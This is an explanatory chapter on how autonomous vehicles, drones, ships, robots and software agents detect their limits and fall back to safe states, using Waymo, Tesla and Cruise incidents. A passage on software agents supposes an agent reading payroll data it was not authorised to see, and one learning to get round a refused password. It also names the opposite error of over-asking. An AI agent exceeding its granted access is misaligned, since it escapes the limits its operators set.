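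Switching matters because control may pass between the machine and a person. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a ship that can navigate itself only in wide channels. If it keeps control as the channel narrows, the task may exceed its abilities. If it wrongly gives up control in a wide channel, the crew may not be ready to take over. Their model has four states, according to whether the system is inside or outside its domain and whether it is operating autonomously. Two of the 12 transitions between these states should never happen, both of which take a system from human control to autonomous operation outside its domain.

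### Robotaxis and flooded roads

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has had repeated trouble with this kind of boundary on flooded roads. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, gives the company's account of one incident. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but kept going.

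The car's sensors had therefore largely worked. The case resembles the row in the delivery robot's decision table where the robot detects an object and drives towards it more slowly. According to the filing, on higher-speed roads the software might slow down but not stop for a lane that it had identified as potentially impassable. Uncertainty about whether the lane was passable may have been part of the difficulty, because most water on roads is shallow and a car that stops for every puddle on a fast road may be hit from behind.

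Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, used weather-related controls and map changes to stop cars driving where and when fast roads were more likely to flood. These limits are easier to apply than the judgement they replaced, which the cars made badly. But rain warnings cover wide areas and floods are often local, so restrictions strict enough to avoid every flood would also keep cars off many dry roads.

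All the affected vehicles had the interim remedy by the end of 20 April. A month later, Waymo cars drove onto flooded roads again, and one stopped in Atlanta in water almost up to its headlights, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). The recall concerned higher-speed roads, so the restrictions may not have applied to that street.

During heavy rain in San Francisco in November, several Waymo robotaxis blocked junctions, and one stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes them as seemingly unable or unwilling to drive through the water. Stopping is usually better than driving into deep water, but these cars apparently recognised the limit only when they reached it and were already in other people's way.

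Waymo suspended the service, then suspended it again on 23 November because of forecast storms. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). People at the company recognised the limit from forecasts for the whole area. This is a reasonable way to avoid a predictable storm, but it gives no protection against hazards that weather forecasts don't cover, such as a burst water main.

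Information from outside the car can also explain what its sensors detect. A car at a junction with no working traffic lights can't tell from the junction alone whether one set has failed or the whole district has lost power. Waymo began giving its fleet specific information about outages after its taxis blocked streets during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, according to the company's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

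Maps can be misleading when road conditions change. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons. The car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might wrongly prioritise avoiding other hazards. Better cone detection would help only with the first problem.

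These incidents don't show how often the cars miss a limit. Calculating that would require knowing how many floods and construction zones the cars recognised and handled properly, and how many they didn't.

### Detecting a fault in the system itself

If a sensor fails completely, its signal usually stops, which is easy to notice. A sensor that keeps sending plausible but wrong readings is more dangerous. A system can look for such faults by comparing each reading with something else:

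- If part of a camera's image stays the same while the robot is moving, something is probably stuck to the lens.
- If the wheels indicate that the robot has travelled 10 m but its lidar indicates 9 m, at least one of them is wrong. A third measurement can help show which.
- If the robot commands a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² and achieves only 1.0 m/s², the brakes have weakened or the floor is slippery.

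The brake comparison works only when the robot brakes. If the robot rarely brakes hard, a brake fault may go undetected until somebody steps in front of it. A short braking test at the start of each shift would avoid this. The monitor can also be faulty, so developers have to analyse it like any other part.

The Safety Critical Systems Club lists sensor health checks as a component of a self-driving car's architecture, separate from computations such as route planning. A recent US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving shows why these checks are difficult when all the sensors are of one kind. Full Self-Driving relies entirely on cameras to observe the road, and is a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise and take over from when necessary. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a system to detect when glare, dust or other conditions had degraded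 the cameras' view.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines nine crashes, one of them fatal. In these crashes, Tesla's system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla has since developed an update that, by its own analysis, might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). It is ongoing, and any defect is still only alleged.

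A system that relies on cameras has to judge the quality of its images mostly from the images themselves. Haze over an empty road may look much like haze that hides a lorry. Radar could reveal the difference, because it doesn't depend on visible light. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for all materials related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

The agency also asked how long the system takes to recognise a problem after something first obscures the view, and then how long it takes to alert the driver and to disengage. The delays before the alert plus the driver's reaction time make up the *t* in the stopping-distance formula.

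Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and its monitor takes 1 s to recognise glare and another 0.5 s to sound an alert. If the driver then needs 3 s to understand the alert and react, the car covers 135 m before it starts braking. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 64 m, for a total of about 200 m. If a stationary lorry is 150 m ahead when the glare begins, the car will hit it even though the monitor detected the glare, and a test that records only whether an alert occurred would count this as a success.

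### How an ability graph traces the effects of a fault

A robot that detects a dirty sensor still has to work out whether it can continue. An ability graph helps by showing which abilities depend on which parts. During design, engineers draw a skill graph, with the main skill at the top, the skills it requires below, and sensors and actuators at the bottom. While the system runs, software adds a measure of how well each item is working, which turns the skill graph into an ability graph.

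For the office delivery robot, the top item could be "travel along the corridor without hitting anyone". This depends on detecting people, which requires the sensors, and on stopping in time, which requires the brakes and the grip of the wheels. If a sensor loses range, the robot becomes less able to detect people, and therefore less able to travel without hitting them.

The simplest version gives each item a score from 0 to 1. An ability takes the lowest score among the items below it if it needs all of them, or the highest if they can substitute for one another. This is easy to calculate, but it can hide dangerous combinations. The example below assumes the robot travels at 1.5 m/s and has a reaction time of 0.4 s.

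| Condition of the robot | Detection range | Deceleration | Distance needed to stop | Lowest score | Can it keep its speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 3.0 m | 1.5 m/s² | 1.35 m | 1.0 | Yes |
| Dirty sensor | 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s² | 1.35 m | 0.5 | Yes |
| Weak brakes | 3.0 m | 1.0 m/s² | 1.73 m | 0.67 | Yes |
| Both faults | 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s² | 1.73 m | 0.5 | No |

The scores compare each part with its healthy state. A robot with a dirty sensor scores 0.5 and can still stop in time for a stationary person. If its brakes are also weak, it still scores 0.5 but can stop in time only if it slows to below 1.4 m/s. Separate alarms for the sensor and the brakes could also miss this, because each fault is acceptable on its own. The graph therefore needs to pass physical quantities upward, such as detection range in metres, so that the robot can compare them with what it needs to stop in time.

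An ability graph also covers only the dependencies its designers include. If they leave out wheel grip, a wet floor won't affect the robot's estimate of how well it can stop, even if every other monitor works.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A camera may be clean and working while the scene is unlike anything the neural network encountered in training. Most classifiers must still assign one of their existing labels, so a person in an inflatable costume may be labelled as furniture. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise such inputs. One Safety Critical Systems Club objective is that a system should tolerate operational inputs inconsistent with its training inputs, although a system could do this without recognising them, for instance by always moving slowly.

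An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. One simple score uses the probability that the network assigns to the most likely label, since a low probability may indicate an unfamiliar input. Other scores measure how far the network's internal representation of the input is from those of the training data, or how much the outputs of several separately trained networks differ.

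With a lower threshold, the detector catches more unfamiliar inputs but also raises more false alarms. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then report how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. That setting is useful for comparing detectors, but a robot couldn't work with it. If the robot's camera takes 10 images a second, rejecting 5% of familiar images would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would still mean 36 false alarms an hour, and the detector would miss more unfamiliar images because this requires a higher threshold.

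The robot could wait for five alarms in a row before it reacts. This would remove isolated false alarms, but the same reflection may cause one in every image. Waiting would also delay the reaction by half a second, during which a robot at 1.5 m/s travels 0.75 m.

An out-of-distribution detector flags unfamiliar inputs, which aren't always the dangerous ones. It may flag a new poster on an office wall, which doesn't affect safety, but may not flag an image taken through a clean glass door that blocks the way. A low out-of-distribution score is therefore weak evidence that the way ahead is clear.

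Sometimes a simple check works better than an out-of-distribution detector. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that finds tumours in medical images but, because of gaps in its training data, is suitable only for patients aged 40–45 and 65–85. A scan of a 55-year-old may look ordinary, so the detector could easily accept it. Checking the patient's date of birth would be more reliable.

### Staying within what people have authorised

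An autonomous system may be unable to detect a limit on its authority from its surroundings. In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites, the Los Angeles Times reports. The order didn't change the roads or the cars' sensors, so the cars couldn't have detected it through self-monitoring, and somebody had to give them that information.

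A taxi that has been told about a ban on freeways can follow it by using its map. Limits that depend on purpose are harder to follow. Suppose the office delivery robot can open the door of a records room because it delivers there every Tuesday. On Wednesday, the door still opens and the floor is still clear, but the robot doesn't have permission to enter because it has no delivery to make there.

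Software agents face an acute form of this problem. These programs, usually built around a language model, carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why a sales report is wrong, and gives it a password for the sales database. The password also opens the payroll database. Reading the payroll data might help explain the error, but nobody has authorised the agent to do so.

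To recognise this limit, the agent needs a record of what it may do, on which systems and for how long. Before each action, it has to predict what the action will affect and compare this with the record. Any of these steps can go wrong. The instructions may not mention the payroll. A command to delete temporary files may also delete a colleague's work because the agent didn't detect that both were in the same folder. An agent that delegates part of the task to another agent may pass on the goal without the restrictions.

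Developers can enforce some limits from outside the agent. In this example, the safest solution is a password that opens only the sales database, just as the safest way to keep an industrial truck out of a room may be to lock the door. Such limits work even if the agent misjudges its authority. But access controls usually apply to systems and commands, not to purposes. An agent allowed to send email can use the same command to send the sales figures to the finance director or to a competitor.

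Software agents can make the same two kinds of error as physical machines. An agent that reads the payroll has missed a limit, while one that asks permission to open every file is reporting limits that aren't there. Too many false alarms can weaken the protection, because people may start to approve requests without reading them. Margins also work for both machines and agents. A drone can stay well below its maximum wind speed, and an agent can treat an action as forbidden until somebody confirms that it is allowed.

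The comparison is less helpful when a system is approaching a limit. A car in thickening fog may have several minutes to measure the change and slow down, but an agent can go from a permitted action to a forbidden one with a single command, and the previous command may give no sign that the limit is near. Developers therefore can't rely on gradual warning signs and need a check before every action that could have serious effects.

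Agents also have a much wider choice of actions. A car's route planner chooses among roads on a map, so developers can keep it off freeways by removing them from the map. An agent can write new commands and combine tools in ways nobody has listed. If its training rewards only finished tasks, it may learn to treat a refused password as an obstacle to get round, as a route planner treats a closed road.

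Tests of whether an agent stays within its authority should include tasks that are easier to finish by exceeding it. They should also include tasks that require unusual but permitted actions, because an agent could get a perfect score on the first kind by refusing to do anything. The tests also need many tasks. An agent that exceeds its authority in one task in 1,000 may seem careful in a short trial, but a company that gives it 20,000 tasks a day should expect about 20 unauthorised actions daily.

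## Reaching a safe condition when the mission cannot continue

A software agent that lacks permission to open a file can usually leave it closed, but a car on a motorway, a drone in the air or a ship under way cannot simply do nothing, because it would keep moving. A system's fallback is what it does when it can no longer continue its mission safely, and its minimal risk condition is the stable state that the fallback aims for.

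A fallback has five steps. In the table below, a driverless car on a motorway has lost its forward-facing lidar.

| Step | What the car needs to do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Detect the fault | It detects the fault so late that it can only brake hard |
| Choice of target | Pick a state and a place, such as parked in a lay-by 800 m ahead | Roadworks have closed the lay-by |
| Manoeuvre | Slow down, change lanes and stop | The lane change depends on the sensor that failed |
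| Holding | Stay put with its brakes on and its warning lights flashing | The battery runs flat and the lights go out |
| Recovery | Wait for a repair, a tow or permission to continue | Nobody comes for an hour, or the car sets off again with the same fault |

A test that ends when the car stops covers only the first three steps. The last two matter just as much, because the longer a car remains stopped, the more danger it may face or cause.

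### Definitions and the new UN regulation

SAE International's standard J3016 sets out the widely used levels of driving automation. Its 2021 edition, issued jointly with ISO, defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system prompts them. At levels 4 and 5, the system must reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

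A car that halts across a railway line is stable and stopped, as the first half of the definition of a minimal risk condition requires, but it fails the second half because stopping there makes a crash more likely. A developer who takes the term to mean only "stopped" will miss this problem.

The United Nations' new regulation on automated driving systems uses a more modest term, "mitigated risk condition". The UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for the regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It isn't in force yet. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the countries in the underlying agreement have until the end of January 2027 to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

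Manufacturers will then have to maintain an audited safety management system, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor the vehicles' performance on the road (UN News, 2026). This leaves most of the justification to the manufacturer's safety case, including the argument about where a vehicle may stop.

In April 2026, SAE pointed out that the draft would make manufacturers report a vehicle that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations. A car that stopped on a railway line could therefore have gone unreported. The draft also didn't define an unsafe place. Amendments in June changed some of the fallback requirements, GlobalAutoRegs notes, and regulators expect to vote in March 2027 on a guidance document that covers mitigated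 risk conditions.

### Stopping in lane, pulling over, carrying on or handing over

Stopping in its lane is the least demanding manoeuvre for a damaged car, which doesn't have to check whether another lane is free. Braking from 30 m/s (108 km/h) at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds and about 113 m. ISO's standard on such manoeuvres, whose first part appeared in 2024, also covers a straight stop for a car that can no longer follow its lane.

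The remaining risk is a collision from behind. A following driver travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), who reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 7 m/s², needs about 109 m to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 80 m away, the driver will hit it at about 73 km/h.

Pulling over removes the car from traffic, but more of its equipment has to keep working. At 15 m/s, a car takes about 53 seconds to reach a lay-by 800 m ahead. Its backup power, steering and brakes have to last seven times as long as for a stop in lane, and its sensors have to cover the lanes it crosses. Pulling over can also cause harm directly. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi that was pulling over dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it.

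A third choice is to carry on within a reduced operating domain, as the shuttle with failed long-range sensors does. Some systems have to do this. In another example from Hawkins and colleagues, an autonomous pump that delivers insulin to intensive care patients loses its connection to their electronic records. It must then keep the infusion rate unchanged until the connection returns or a health professional steps in.

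Switching off the pump would deprive the patient of insulin. Keeping the current rate is better, but only for a time, because a patient who stops eating may soon need less insulin. The pump therefore needs a way to call a nurse before that rate becomes dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues also want the pump to avoid distracting nurses with unnecessary alarms, so the developers have to work out how long each patient can safely wait.

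The last option is to hand control to a person. Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers have taken around 35 seconds to steer an autonomous car steadily after taking control. At 30 m/s, the car travels more than a kilometre in that time. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, normally requires the system to wait at least ten seconds for the driver to respond before it starts to stop the car. A driver who takes the wheel at the tenth second complies with the rule but may still be steering badly several hundred metres later.

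Handing control to a person raises problems besides speed. People monitor machines poorly over long periods and lose skills they rarely practise. Handovers also tend to come when conditions are at their worst. The driver may misread a safe manoeuvre and override it, or the driver and the car may each leave the steering to the other. Hawkins and colleagues allow for cases where nobody is available to take over, and continuing autonomously may then be the safest option, even outside the operating domain.

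In Hawkins and colleagues' model of transitions across the boundary, returning inside is a move to lower risk that a system may actively seek. An autonomous submersible that has sunk too deep can rise again, but a car in a violent storm can't change the weather, so its developers need a separate plan, which the researchers call a minimum risk strategy.

They also point out that the people who formally accept a risk are often not the ones exposed to it. For example, automotive engineers decide whether a car should stop in its lane, but its passengers and the drivers behind it face the consequences.

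### Fallback as a move between states of risk

*From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2018) offers a way to compare these choices. Its goal is that an automated vehicle can always reach the "safest possible state" for the hazards present. In its model, each hazard is in one of four kinds of phase, listed here from worst to best: it has contributed to a mishap, it is active, a countermeasure has mitigated it, or it is inactive. The vehicle's state is the list of phases of all its hazards.

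One state is at least as good as another if it is at least as good for every hazard:

$$\sigma \leq_m \sigma' \iff p_i \leq p'_i \text{ for every hazard } i$$

Here $p_i$ is the phase of hazard *i* in state σ, and $p'_i$ is its phase in σ′. An action that moves the vehicle to a better state is a mitigation, and one that moves it to a worse state is an endangerment. The table applies this to the motorway car, which was in the fast lane when its lidar failed.

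| State | Hitting something ahead | Being hit from behind |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on at normal speed | Active | Inactive |
| Stopped in the fast lane | Mitigated | Active |
| Stopped in a lay-by | Mitigated | Inactive |

The lay-by is better than either of the other states. Driving on and stopping in the fast lane can't be ranked under the model, because each is better for one hazard and worse for the other. By these definitions, the emergency stop is therefore neither a mitigation nor an endangerment. A developer who lists only the hazard ahead will see the stop as an improvement, because the list omits the hazard it makes worse. The first column can reach "inactive" only through the recovery step, because the lidar stays broken until then.

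Developers need probabilities and severities to choose between states that the model can't rank. Suppose driving to the lay-by carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious crash, while a car stopped in the fast lane has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being hit each minute. The two risks are equal if the car is stopped for five minutes. If a recovery truck takes twenty, stopping in lane is about four times as dangerous as driving on. The best manoeuvre therefore depends on how quickly help can arrive, which the car's sensors can't measure.

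Gleirscher and Kugele include such weights, but one of their formulas can understate the danger. It combines the probability of reaching any of a chosen set of mishaps with the severity of the mildest one. If the set includes both a dented bumper and a collision with a train, the formula uses the severity of the dented bumper. Analysts can avoid this by treating fatal outcomes separately. The framework is a design aid, illustrated with an example vehicle and three hazards, so it provides no evidence about how well real cars choose.

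### A car on a level crossing

A train travelling at 40 m/s and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs more than 1,100 m to stop, so its driver may be unable to avoid hitting a car on the line, no matter how early the warning lights come on. The car needs only about ten seconds to clear 15 m of crossing at walking pace.

An autonomous car that develops a serious fault on a railway crossing needs enough reserve to reach the other side. It has to detect from its map or cameras that it is on a crossing, and it needs backup power and a second steering actuator to get clear. The software also has to suspend its rule for stopping the car until the car is off the crossing. Cutting power to the motor whenever the software detects a serious fault might be sensible in a car park, but here it will strand the car on the rails.

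It is easier still to avoid starting the crossing. Careful drivers wait until there is space for their car on the far side, and an automated car can do the same. It can also stop before the line if it has a minor fault that might get worse.

Regulation 157 accepts a stop in lane, but only for systems restricted to roads with a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. Such roads rarely have level crossings. A manufacturer who used the same fallback on ordinary roads would be assuming that the vehicle is unlikely to stop on a level crossing. Under the new UN regulation, the manufacturer would have to justify using the fallback there in the safety case.

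### A drone that loses its radio link

A drone that loses its radio link may still work perfectly, but nobody can send it new instructions, so it needs instructions for this situation before takeoff. It can hover and wait for the link to return, continue along its route, fly home, land where it is, or cut its motors and release a parachute. Any of these could be the worst choice in some situations. Hovering drains the battery, and landing immediately could put the drone on a road or in a lake.

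A drone that has to abandon its mission may not have enough energy to fly home. Suppose it flies at 15 m/s through the air, with a 5 m/s wind behind it on the way out. It covers the ground at 20 m/s going out but at only 10 m/s coming back. With a 12-minute battery, it has to turn back after 4 minutes, 4.8 km from home. If the link fails after 5 minutes, the drone still has more than half its charge, but it will come down 1.8 km short of home.

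The drone therefore needs a running estimate of the wind, an energy reserve, and a pre-planned route with landing sites close enough together that one is always within reach. The return route also needs planning, because a straight line home may cross a hill or an airfield that the outward route avoided. If the operator gives air traffic controllers the plan in advance, they can keep other aircraft away from a drone that no longer responds.

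Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar arrangement on satellites, which lose contact with the ground for long periods. A satellite in trouble enters a safe mode in which it turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the Earth and listens for commands. The drone has less time and flies over people, but it can likewise protect the functions it needs to recover.

In the United States, the general rules for small drones, Part 107, require the pilot to make sure that the drone poses no undue hazard if control fails for any reason, but they don't specify how. They also require the pilot or an observer to be able to see the drone, which limits how far it can stray. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. An operator who can't use such rules needs a waiver for these flights and has to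 show that they will be safe without anyone watching the drone.

### A ship that cannot brake

A ship slows down mainly by reversing its propeller, and a large one may travel a kilometre or more before it stops. If the engine fails, the ship can no longer brake this way, and it drifts with the wind and current. Slowing down also makes a ship harder to steer, because a rudder works poorly without water flowing past it. In open water, a ship with a sensor fault may therefore be safer moving slowly ahead than lying still.

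Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship loses power three nautical miles from a rocky shore and drifts towards it at 1.5 knots. It will run aground in two hours. If the nearest tug is three hours away, the ship has to delay the grounding by at least an hour. An anchor would do this if the water is shallow enough for the chain and the anchor holds in the seabed. Otherwise, the ship needs a second means of propulsion with its own stored energy.

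On an ordinary ship, the crew can release the anchor by hand and take a line from a tug. An uncrewed ship needs an anchor that someone ashore can release or that drops automatically, and a towing point that the tug's crew can use without help. These are safety-specific capabilities because the ship doesn't need them to carry cargo. The release mechanism also needs its own battery, because the usual reason for an emergency anchor drop is that the main power has failed.

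A ship's route affects how often it will need to fall back to a safe condition. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that an autonomous ship that can navigate itself only in wide channels might take a route with more wide channels. A ship that passes ten miles from the rocks also has several more hours to wait for a tug than one that passes close to them.

International collision rules require a vessel that can't manoeuvre to signal this with two red lights at night or two black balls by day. An uncrewed ship has to switch on the lights or raise the balls by itself. The International Maritime Organization's 2025 timetable for its code on autonomous ships called for a voluntary version in May 2026 and a mandatory one in force by 2032. The voluntary version wouldn't replace the collision rules or existing safety conventions.

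### A two-legged robot without power

When someone presses the emergency stop on an industrial arm, the machine loses power and its brakes lock the joints. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting their power makes it fall over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button.

If a 1.7 m tall robot topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. If the robot has an evenly distributed mass of 70 kg, the fall releases about 580 joules, roughly as much as a 30 kg sack dropped from 2 m. The robot could land anywhere within 1.7 m of its feet, or further if it was walking.

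The robot therefore needs a controlled descent. It could crouch or kneel, lower anything it is carrying, and cut the power only when it can no longer fall. If this takes two seconds and the motors draw 1,000 watts, the descent uses 2,000 joules, which a small battery can easily store. It is harder to ensure that the battery, balance sensors and software still work after the fault that triggered the stop. If a leg motor has failed, the robot may be unable to kneel. In that case, it should at least fall away from people and use its remaining joints to absorb some of the energy of the fall.

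Even a robot that can lower itself to the ground perfectly needs space and time to do it. A robot halfway up a staircase has nowhere to kneel, and one that is crushing somebody's hand needs to release it before doing anything else. Developers may need to design several kinds of stop and a reliable way for the robot to select the right one.

General machinery standards partly allow for machines that need power to stop safely. An emergency stop may cut power immediately or after bringing the machine to a controlled halt, and a controlled descent fits the second type. In 2025, ISO was drafting ISO 25785-1, a dedicated standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Without such a standard, a manufacturer has to show from its own risk assessment that keeping the power on for two more seconds is safer than cutting it immediately.

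### The San Francisco power cut

All four cases involve a single machine, but on the afternoon of 20 December 2025, hundreds of robotaxis in San Francisco ran into the same difficulty. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve round them.

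The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo says they crossed more than 7,000 that day. In some cases, though, a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for an answer. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Cars waiting for answers stayed at the junctions, which added to the congestion.

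Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and that the commission counts as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that not all of the stops happened at dark signals and some had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic.

The rest of the stops ended when someone retrieved the car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 of these manual retrievals. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it apparently counted stops rather than cars.

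*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) adds what the city's emergency crews encountered. The table below combines the city's account with Waymo's.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's first detections of dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number |
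| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | Most reports from the public and city staff arrive |

SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a bus or tram, once for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved themselves, but the city had records of at least four.

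The city admits that it didn't design its records for this purpose and can't always separate the cars' effects from the power cut's. It also believes that busy staff underreported incidents. But the ambulance and fire crew cases have recorded times, and they are enough to show that a stationary car can cause serious delay without touching anyone.

The cars went wrong mainly in the fourth of the five steps. A careful driver stops briefly at a dark junction, but these cars stayed stopped, with no time limit, until a person answered. On a normal day somebody answers quickly, so the arrangement would have looked safe in any test of a single car.

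Remote assistance can fail suddenly when requests exceed capacity. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, waits are short. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute and reaches 300 cars after half an hour. The last car will then wait seven and a half minutes, even if it only needs permission to cross an empty junction. Waiting cars also block others, which may then need help too.

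The developers assumed that cars would request help independently of one another, which is like assuming that three sensors will fail independently when all of them can miss the same pane of glass. An operator can plan for a few cars needing help at unrelated times, but a power cut, flood or earthquake can cause hundreds to request it at once.

Early reports raised another possible cause, because the outage also knocked out cellular networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned of what could happen when robotaxis lose contact with their remote assistants. In its filing, Waymo blames the queue and doesn't mention a lost connection. A car stuck at a junction looks the same in either case, but adding assistants wouldn't help one that can't reach them.

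Waymo has since made changes that address the queue. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars that receive this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director told the city's supervisors, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company has also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

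These are sensible changes for the next power cut, as long as the message reaches the cars. They would help less in other events that stop many cars at once. A more general remedy would be to limit how long a car may wait in a junction. After a minute without an answer, for example, it could cross slowly if its sensors show that the way is clear, or turn into the nearest side street and park. Cars would need to do this without a radio link, and without all choosing the same side street.

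San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans from robotaxi companies, with joint exercises and stricter requirements for larger fleets. It makes sense to require more of larger fleets because a thousand stranded cars could close the routes that fire engines use after an earthquake, while ten would be a nuisance. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to say how many cars it has for each remote assistant or when it would increase its capacity. Without those figures, the city can't work out how large an outage would have to be to fill the queue again.

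## Responding to accidents, emergency services and people in distress

During the San Francisco power cut, a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The ambulance crew weren't Waymo's customers, but they needed its car to get out of their way as well as avoid hitting them. Human operators deal with such encounters because the law requires it, because they were trained to, or out of ordinary decency. A driver who hits somebody gets out to check on them, and a captain who sees a distress flare changes course. A machine that replaces them won't do these things unless its developers provide for it.

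### The Cruise collision of October 2023

When a car pulls over because of a sensor fault, it is normally safe to assume that nobody is underneath it, but after a collision that assumption is dangerous. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, learned this from an accident in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. Cruise (2024) later filed two reports on the accident with California's Public Utilities Commission, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise paid for both, and the public version of Exponent's report has large redactions.

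An empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which also hit her. The Nissan's driver fled. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

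| Time | What happened | How the Cruise car's software responded |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | She steps onto the crossing | It predicts that she will clear the lane in time, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 s | The Nissan is heading towards her | It predicts both their paths but checks them only against the car's own route |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | It holds the car at about 17.6 mph and soon starts to lose track of her |
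| −0.78 s | She lands in the car's lane, 6.5 m ahead | It lets the car speed up slightly |
| −0.25 s | She is lying just in front of the car | It detects something in the way, then brakes and steers |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | It records a collision on the car's side |
| +1.78 s | The car stops with her underneath | It selects a pullover |
| +1.83 s | The car moves off, dragging her | It continues the pullover at up to 7.7 mph |
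| +5.8 s | Her body has been holding back one of the wheels | It detects inconsistent wheel speeds and begins to stop the car |
| +8.8 s | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on | It keeps the car still |

The software chose its response to a collision based on the type of object, the part of the car that had made contact and the likely severity. It treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable road user, so its failure to recognise her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage. However, its mistake about her position changed the response. The software located the impact using the sensors' last tracking data, but she was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision, but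 instead it commanded the car to pull over into the outermost lane.

The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and the car moved off to find another. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still despite the first error.

One of the car's cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped only because it mistook the mismatch in its wheel speeds for a mechanical fault. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a safety engineer's review of the two reports.

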